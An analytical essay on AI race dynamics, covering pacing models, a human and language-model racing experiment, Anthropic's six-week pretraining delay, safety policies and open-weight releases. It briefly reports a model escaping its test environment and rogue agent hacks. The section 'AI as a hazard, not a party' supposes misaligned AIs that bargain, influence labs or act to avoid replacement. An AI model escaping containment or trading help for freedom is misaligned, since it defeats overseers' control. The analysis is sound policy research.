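An earlier model shows that even full visibility has limits. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) assumes that two firms advance at the same speed until they stop for good, and that the risk ends when both have stopped. In one example, as capability increases, the prize grows at a rate of 0.3 and the hazard rises exponentially from 0.2 at a rate of 0.4. If the firms always split the market evenly, they stop at a capability of about 1.0, where the hazard is 0.3. If the more capable firm wins a larger share, the frontier can reach about 3.5, where the hazard is 0.8.

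When a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped, the firm that stops first loses ground and still faces the risk that its rival creates. If the delay is long enough, racing until a catastrophe happens becomes an equilibrium. If the delay is shorter, the firms always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second.

Whether firms race also depends on how strongly each suspects that its rival will never stop. If the suspicion is strong, both firms race until catastrophe. If it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to the end. In the moderate case, getting news of the rival's actions somewhat faster can make things worse, because a firm then loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped than by stopping first. Very fast news solves this problem, because a firm that stops can count on its rival to respond quickly.

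Both these models have only two firms, although Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Gan (2026) models several labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and finds that extra competitors can make each lab race harder.

### What people do in a race

The models assume that firms calculate their interests correctly. To see how people behave, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 participants online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company.

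In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

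But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The table shows expected earnings in a nine-round race and how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum setback risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against an always-Safe rival | Unsafe choices |
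|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

A single Unsafe choice could win the whole prize at little risk. But if both players in the 90 percent group kept choosing Unsafe, they could expect to lose nearly everything. People in that group still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted fewer Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no difference. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, did not predict their choices either. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, chose Unsafe significantly more often than the other groups.

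People's clearest tendency was to follow their opponents. The odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent chose Unsafe as after the opponent chose Safe. If AI companies behave the same way, one company's decision to speed up or hold back could spread to others.

The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. In the most detailed analysis, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had just chosen Safe, but this result was barely significant. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. The researchers planned neither these analyses nor the one about following opponents before they collected the data.

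The experiment also left out the shared danger that makes pacing attractive in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, and only if that player had won or tied. Every participant had a rival, so the results cannot show how much competition increased risk-taking. People playing online for a few pounds may also behave differently from executives with billions of dollars at stake.

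### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models in August 2026. Each model played against a copy of itself, and the researchers compared 60 records of play per model with those of 340 people. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
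| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but people mostly responded to what their opponent had just done, and GPT-5.4-nano hardly did. The researchers sorted all the records into eleven common patterns of play. Human records appeared in all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three. If many companies took strategic advice from the same model, their market might therefore be less varied than one run by people, and either much safer or much more dangerous.

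Instructions also strongly affected the models' choices. The researchers told some models that they were playing an executive with a certain attitude to risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The choices may therefore reflect the prompt more than any lasting preference in the model.

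Two of the models also played in races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83 and 87 percent. Risk-taking did not increase steadily as the number of rivals grew. But each combination of model, group size and risk level had only ten races, and the payoffs in each round changed with the number of players.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues asked a different, fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 685 questions about the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it correctly worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and the expected payoff only 17 percent. The seven models in the main comparison did not take this test and might have done better.

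### AI as a hazard, not a party

In all of these models and experiments, AI is a hazard that cannot make an offer, accept one or decide whether to attack. Catastrophe occurs at a rate that depends on capability and safety, or is determined by a random draw at the end of the race. This approach is reasonable for accidents, but it leaves out much of what matters when a misaligned AI has its own goals.

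An AI that can bargain would respond to the terms it is offered. If it expected a deal to leave it a fair share of computing power, it might have little reason to fight, which would lower the hazard at the same level of capability. But it might act sooner if it expected developers to use a slowdown to find and remove misaligned systems. How fast developers go would then affect the danger in ways that a fixed hazard does not capture.

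In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that keep to a pace of g = 1/2, exactly the safety threshold, face no risk, but that pace could still be too fast for a bargain. If each unit of capability adds 0.40 to the AI side's chance of winning a conflict, and the parties can renegotiate once per unit of time, the step size is 1/2 × 0.40 = 0.20, which is above the limit of 0.15 in the earlier examples.

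The AI might also try to influence the race. It could offer a trailing company a way to catch up in return for more freedom to act, and a company that expects to lose would have the most reason to accept. If AI systems want to improve themselves, as Goldstein expects, they would usually favor racing. But an AI that expected its developer to replace it with a successor that had different goals might prefer a slower pace, and could have good reason to help people maintain it.

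## What one developer achieves by slowing down alone

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep to a slow pace if each expects the other to do the same. A developer worried about the danger today can't count on its rivals to slow down, so it has to decide whether to slow down alone and whether that would help much. Gan calculates how much it would help, using a model with several competing AI labs. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tried a small slowdown of its own in November 2026.

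### Gan's model of a takeoff

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and research on stronger models. Safety research always gets 5 percent, so each lab chooses only the share that goes to stronger models, and that share stays the same for the whole period.

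If a lab halves the share of its computing power that goes into research, from 50 to 25 percent, the takeoff lengthens from 18 months to only about 22. The effect is modest because computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does, and quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of progress.

Any lab's AI can cause a catastrophe, which ruins all the labs. Part of the hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and this part adds up month by month. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research lowers both parts, and a year of it cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64 percent. A slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous level, but it also spends longer there. In Gan's main scenario, the extra knowledge lowers the hazard by more than the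 extra time raises it. Three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff.

If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps its ordinary business, and one also wins a prize for market leadership. A lab that arrives a year before two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three arrive together.

### The hurdle for one more month

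Gan works out when a lab would accept one more month of delay, using these quantities:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate.
- k is the contest sensitivity, which measures how much each month of head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize.
- s is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain.
- V is the value of a month, meaning the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard over the takeoff if all labs slow down together.

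Suppose N equally advanced labs are racing and one of them considers arriving a month later.

- Its own AI accounts for 1/N of the total hazard, so the total falls by V/N.
- It receives its earnings a month later, which costs it a fraction r of their value.
- Its chance of winning the prize falls by k(N − 1)/N². The prize is worth N × s times the lab's expected earnings, so this costs it a fraction k(N − 1)s/N of those earnings.

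The delay is worthwhile for the lab only if V/N is at least r + k(N − 1)s/N. Multiplying by N gives the racing hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)s

A common rule is a limit on development speed that binds every lab it covers. When it delays every lab by a month, the hazard falls by the full V and no lab's odds of winning change. The labs as a group then gain whenever V is at least r.

Gan's main scenario has three labs, with r = 0.25 percent a month, k = 0.075 and s = 0.5. The racing hurdle has three parts:

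| Source of the hurdle | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard that the lab imposes on the other two | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | k(N − 1)s | 7.5 |
| Total | Nr + k(N − 1)s | 8.25 |

The middle part arises because a lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates, so a delay must remove three times as much hazard to justify the same sacrifice. In total, a month of delay must do 33 times as much good to be worthwhile for a racing lab as it must under a common rule.

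The value of a month shrinks as labs slow down, because safety research has by then removed much of the hazard. Racing labs stop slowing at a research share of 50 percent, where V is still 8.3 percent a month. A common rule that maximizes the labs' joint earnings takes them much further:

| Case | Research share | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
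| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, so by the end even a 0.06 percent share is more than the whole lab had at the start.

The hurdle rises from 5.0 percent a month with two labs to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. With four or five labs, each lab puts everything into research except the 5 percent set aside for safety. Gan assumes that the number of labs doesn't change the total hazard at a given pace, so these differences come entirely from the labs' incentives.

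### When only one lab slows down

Gan then has one of the three labs slow down by itself and lets the other two adjust.

| Slow lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all labs slow as much | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

If one lab slows all the way to the level a common rule would set, its rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, a reduction 27 percent as large as the rule would achieve if it applied to everyone. Most of that reduction comes from the slow lab no longer adding much hazard. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent.

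Gan's payoff formula also implies that the rivals get most of the benefit from one lab slowing down. The slow lab's chance of winning the prize drops from 33 percent to about 1 percent. Its expected earnings fall by about a fifth, even though it is much more likely to avoid a catastrophe. Each rival's expected earnings roughly double, because it faces less danger and has one fewer serious competitor. Under a common rule, all three labs' expected earnings would more than triple.

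Partial restraint is much cheaper. A lab that alone cut its research share to 5 or 10 percent would lose less than 5 percent of its expected earnings, because the lower risk would nearly make up for its worse odds of winning. A company that cared even a little about the harm to everyone else might well accept that loss.

But for a bargain with AI systems, the strongest AI matters more than the total hazard. With both rivals at 35 percent, the first AI to surpass human scientists would arrive after about 20 months instead of 18. If the average step size in the race were 0.25, it would shrink to about 0.22, still well above the limit of 0.15 in the running example. The common rule would reduce it to about 0.07.

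Labs in Gan's model learn nothing from one another, so the model may underestimate how much one lab can slow overall progress by slowing down alone. If the leader also gained half of each rival's advance, then by the earlier formula for shared advances, the leader's step would shrink by a quarter when one of its two rivals stopped advancing.

### Where the figures come from

Gan describes the scenario as illustrative and did not estimate its main inputs from data. The 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent risk and the number of labs come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In the same example, Lifland and colleagues suggest that requiring companies to make a convincing case for safety could reduce the risk to 40 percent. Gan uses that guess to set how quickly safety research lowers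 the hazard.

Gan also assumes that the prize makes up half the value at stake and that racing labs spend 50 percent of their computing power on research. Gan then sets the contest sensitivity to whatever value makes labs choose that 50 percent. The model therefore shows how strongly the prize must attract labs for them to race that hard despite so much danger, but it does not predict how hard they will race.

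The results depend heavily on these choices. If the prize made up a quarter of the value instead of half, with the same contest sensitivity, racing labs would spend only about 8 percent on research and the risk would be 49 percent. If a full-speed takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, no value of the contest sensitivity would make labs settle at 50 percent. With a 12-month takeoff and the sensitivity kept at 0.075, they would go to the 95 percent limit.

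A 75 percent risk is also high compared with most estimates. Surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10 percent, though the surveys do not assume a full-speed takeoff. Gan therefore repeats the analysis with a risk of 25 percent, refitting the model so that labs still race at 50 percent. A common rule then lowers the risk to 4 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the common rule's hurdle. The contest for the prize accounts for just over half the racing hurdle, down from about nine-tenths in the main scenario.

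If one lab slowed to the common rule's level in this version and its rivals did not react, the risk would fall from 25 to about 18.5 percent. This reduction is just under a third of what the common rule would achieve, close to the share in the main scenario. Changing the assumed danger therefore affects the size of the benefit more than it affects the finding that a lone lab achieves only a fraction of what a common rule would.

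### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's trained parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behavior matches what people intend. ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on stronger models to alignment and related projects.

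Earlier in the year, developers had paused training in response to incidents. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the November delay, which makes it a clearer case of a company choosing to slow down.

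In the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project thinks the pause will have much less effect on the danger. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

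That estimate comes from the group's simulation of AI progress, in which a company paused pretraining for six weeks but continued its other research and development. The forecasters measured how much later dangerous capabilities arrived. Because researchers keep finding better methods during the pause, the company can make up most of the lost time once pretraining resumes. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay.

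The same problem affects proposals to limit pretraining for longer. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that developers could keep improving their existing models through later stages of training. They think this alone might produce an AI that matches the best human AI researchers. Meanwhile, unused improvements in pretraining would pile up and make a later jump in capabilities larger.

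In Gan's model, if a six-week delay were fully effective and one of the three labs finished its takeoff six weeks late, the risk would fall by about one percentage point, and that lab's chance of winning the prize would fall from 33 to 31 percent. A three-day delay would barely change either figure.

The delay also looks small compared with the recent acceleration. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, ABC News reported. At that speed, a company makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in 24 months. If it stopped all research for six weeks, it would still make about 21 months' worth.

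Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to mind. The company had been public for less than two weeks and other news may have moved the price, but the rise gives no sign that a modest delay is commercially ruinous.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Rivals and other outsiders cannot easily tell, which makes it harder for rivals to respond with restraint of their own.

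### What safety frameworks allow when a rival goes ahead

Anthropic's earlier safety policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other companies did. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

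The policy makes some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic is confident that the other relevant developers are following the stricter measures, it aims to follow them too.
- If it has a significant lead, it must delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until the lead is gone.
- If a careless rival has caught up, neither commitment requires it to wait.

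Anthropic can still choose to wait in the third case. In a note on version 3.1 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it may pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate.

The change removed less than it might seem, because the old commitment was always conditional. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the old policy also gave the company a perverse incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, since admitting it could force an expensive pause.

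OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has a similar clause that allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The clause covers safeguards, so it gives little guidance on how fast OpenAI should develop stronger models.

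A company could support pacing by publicly promising to match its rivals' restraint, which could give them the confidence that firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need in order to hold back. Such conditional promises are fragile when there are many developers, because one careless developer can release all the others from theirs. Each company also decides for itself whether its rivals have met the conditions, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

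### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can change what its rivals do by setting an example, and calls this a "race to the top". The term means showing that responsible practices are workable and giving other companies commercial reasons to adopt them, rather than building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Recruitment is Amodei's main example. Many people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar influence. Rivals can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its public risk reports help outsiders judge the whole industry.

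At best, this could persuade other labs to follow, which is impossible in Gan's model. If every company adopts a safety practice, the company that started it is no longer at a disadvantage. That company could then reduce much more risk than its own models pose.

Some recent events fit this account. In September, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and later that month six companies signed a White House accord calling for outside audits. OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails on the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). But none of this proves that Anthropic's example caused the response, since a series of alarming incidents had already put every company under pressure.

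In an earlier, less encouraging case, Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Amodei recalled at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held the model back for about six months, partly because it did not want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and the race began. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports his estimate that "probably the world gained a few months".

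Amodei admits that the race to the top also has a drawback. A company has more influence on others when it is in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and that the company can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist.

Gan's results allow a rough test of that claim. In the main scenario, two racing labs face a 53 percent risk and three face 75 percent. If the third lab persuades all of them to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power, AI becomes safer, so the labs race harder and their research share rises from 50 to 75 percent. The risk falls to 54 percent, about the same as if the third lab had never entered. A common rule at the same level of safety research would cut the risk to 4 percent.

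Better safety techniques run into the same problem. With safety research 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept the same pace. But the labs would speed up, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent.

This comparison is probably too harsh on Anthropic. Its founders and investors might otherwise have strengthened another company, and the labs in the model are all equally careful. Safety progress can also make it easier for companies to slow down, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Still, Gan's results show how much a leader's example would have to help to offset the extra competition.

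Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's approach leads others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic doesn't need to be in first place, since Amodei accepts that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind. This seems right, at least when a company gives up only a small part of its lead. If it keeps most of its influence over staff and customers, slowing down somewhat does little harm to its strategy.

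Slowing down is also harder to spread by example than other safety practices. A rival can copy an audit without giving up much, but if it copies a long delay, it may lose the market to a developer that doesn't. In Amodei's September plan, for example, Anthropic committed on its own to outside evaluators but left limits on the rate of progress to industry-wide coordination with government support.

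### Whether to stop without the others

Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that waiting for others is morally wrong. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent that, whatever its rivals do. Häggström wants the leading companies to stop unilaterally and use the decision to raise public awareness.

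In Gan's main scenario, the risk of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points when one lab nearly stops, which would be a large gain for everyone outside the industry. This supports the view more than the phrase "27 percent of the benefit" suggests. The model also leaves out how such a dramatic step might affect voters and governments.

The best argument against slowing down alone is that a careful company's withdrawal could leave the outcome to careless ones. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley illustrates this with an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if Anthropic develops powerful AI quickly and 60 percent if a competitor does. If Anthropic had a one-in-three chance of getting there first, staying in the race would raise the overall chance from 60 to about 67 percent. This small advantage would disappear if Anthropic's presence sped up the race enough to lower the chance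 of a good outcome by 7 percentage points, whoever won.

Dearnaley also assumes that whoever gets there first largely determines the outcome. In Gan's model, a careless lab's AI can still cause a catastrophe when a careful lab is ahead, so even the most careful lab adds to the danger by taking part. Amodei expects well-built AI to be one of the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly. If so, a careful leader could protect people from its rivals' mistakes, but with a lead of only a few months it would have to set up those defenses very quickly.

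## How open-weight releases affect control over the pace

A careful leader can slow down only while its lead lasts, and other developers can shorten that lead by giving their models away. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the weights), so anyone can download, run and modify it. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access over the internet.

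Open weights let a hospital, for example, run a model on its own computers, adapt it to its own work and rely on it not to change or disappear. But releasing weights weakens human control over the pace of AI progress, although Gan's model suggests that complete openness would strengthen it.

### Why nobody can undo a release

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and switch the model off. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Copies end up on private systems that nobody monitors, and users can often reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

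A released model can also keep improving. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out in June. In its announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company attributes every gain to post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Anyone with the GLM-5.2 weights, enough computing power and the necessary skill could have tried the same thing, and a limit on pretraining would not have stopped them.

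Open-weight releases make bargains with AIs harder to keep. If people promise a misaligned AI that they won't retrain it to change its goals as long as it leaves everyone else in peace, the developer of a closed model can keep that promise. But any of the thousands of people who hold a copy of an open-weight model can break it, and the AI has no reason to trust them all. The AI's own promise is just as unreliable, because a user can modify a copy until it no longer shares the goals of the AI that made the deal.

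In Fearon's later model, a declining side can safely give up power in small amounts if it can refuse each concession. A developer that releases weights makes such a concession on everyone's behalf, and the others cannot refuse or reverse it. This makes the unilateralist's curse especially serious, because a single misjudged release is permanent.

People keep some control after an open-weight release. A developer can keep its next model closed, even though it cannot recall the released one. Governments could also restrict the computing power that copies run on, because the largest models need expensive servers. Such restrictions would become less effective as smaller models catch up. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

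### Chinese models in American companies

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a report on how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones.

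IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one model, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months. Both companies run the models without paying the Chinese developers, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American firms use them.

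The chairs compare this with the Chinese telecoms equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. A model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower, because people can rename it, modify it and build it into other products. If a bargain or a safety rule required companies to stop using a particular model, someone would first have to find out where it was being used.

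*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a report whose 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and building American open-weight models. An American alternative would reduce dependence on China, but it would not help people control the pace of AI progress. Nobody could recall its weights either, and if it were stronger than the Chinese models, developers everywhere would have a stronger model to build on.

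### How far open models trail

The usual way to measure how far an open-weight model trails closed models is to find when a closed model first reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index designed to compare models over time. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 337, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

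Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so an average over time is more informative. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. To allow for measurement error, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of those samples. The average lag was four months by this generous test, and six months when the open model had to have the higher score outright.

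The choice of tests matters even more. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, used nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not have trained on. The earlier comparison *How far behind are open models?* separated public from private benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the length of the tasks each model can complete, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a separate cybersecurity index in *The Epoch Brief*.

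| Source | What it measured | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 in five fields | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
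| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the well-known public ones. The shortest lags in the table are therefore probably underestimates. They also leave out unreleased closed models, which may be further ahead.

The gap between open and closed models may be narrowing. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but each new generation of closed models has tended to widen the gap again.

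These lags give a rough idea of how much time a leader has for caution. If a leader stopped completely while an open-weight developer four months behind kept going, the leader would keep its lead for about four months. If the leader slowed to half speed instead, its lead would last about eight months. Closer followers also shorten the delay that Anthropic's policy requires, since that delay ends once the lead is gone.

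### Learning from a rival's outputs

Keeping weights secret does not fully protect a developer's lead. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model on them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but a rival can also do it by paying for access or disguising its requests.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, of distilling US companies' models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), puts the total at billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies spread their requests across many services and used middlemen to get around geographic restrictions,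 and that distillation made development significantly faster and cheaper.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. That reduction would probably not make up for the largest gaps in spending. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power as two Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. Distillation also works less well when the new model is much smaller than the original. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 71.5 percent on a hard science test, while the largest of four models distilled from it scored 62.1 percent and the smallest 33.8 percent.

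Distillation mainly helps followers catch up, because they cannot copy abilities that no available model has. This gives a leader more influence over the pace than it has in Gan's model, where labs learn nothing from one another. A follower that owed half its speed to copying would slow to half speed soon after the leader stopped, so a four-month lead would last about eight months.

A leader could also protect its lead by keeping its best models to itself. But outsiders would then know less about how strong AI had become, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes an agreed pace harder to sustain.

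### How free models change the incentive to race

When an open-weight model matches a closed one, customers have little reason to keep paying for the closed one. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier with similar cybersecurity skills. On tasks that both always solved, the open model cost $0.28 per task and the closed one $12.50.

A closed developer can charge a high price mainly for what open models cannot do yet. To always have something worth the extra money, it needs one major new model a year if its lead over open models lasts 12 months, and three a year if the lead lasts four months. The newsletter Interconnects describes a market roughly like this, in which the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible and open models keep catching up.

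Cheap copies could also discourage racing by making leadership less valuable, since labs in Gan's model slow down sharply when the prize is smaller. The overall effect depends on whether open models take over the whole market or only the part that older closed models used to serve. Many people still pay for the most capable model, which suggests that for now open releases speed leaders up more than they slow them down.

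A shorter lead matters less by itself. Gan's formulas imply that delay is worthwhile for a leader a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals only if it lowers the hazard by at least 7.0 percent a month. If the rivals catch up with the leader, that minimum rises to 8.25 percent.

### If every lab published everything

Gan also considers an ideal form of openness in which every lab immediately publishes each finding about AI capabilities. All labs then work from the same frontier, which moves at a speed set by their average research effort.

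Suppose one of three labs cuts its research by enough to delay its own progress by a month. If findings are private, only that lab arrives late. If all findings are public, the cut delays the shared frontier by a third of a month, and all three labs still arrive together. The lab's decision changes as follows, where V is the amount by which a month's delay by all the labs would lower the total hazard:

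| Effect of the cut on the lab | Private findings | Public findings |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in hazard | V/3 | V/3 |
| Cost of receiving earnings later | 0.25% | 0.08% |
| Cost of worse odds of winning the prize | 2.5% | 0 |
| Smallest V that makes the cut worthwhile | 8.25% | 0.25% |

The hazard falls by the same amount in both columns, because the lab delays a third of the hazard by a month when findings are private and all of it by a third of a month when they are public. But the lab loses much less by slowing down when findings are public. No lab can get ahead, so slowing down no longer reduces its chance of winning. The lab also bears only a third of the loss from delay, which matches its third of the benefit.

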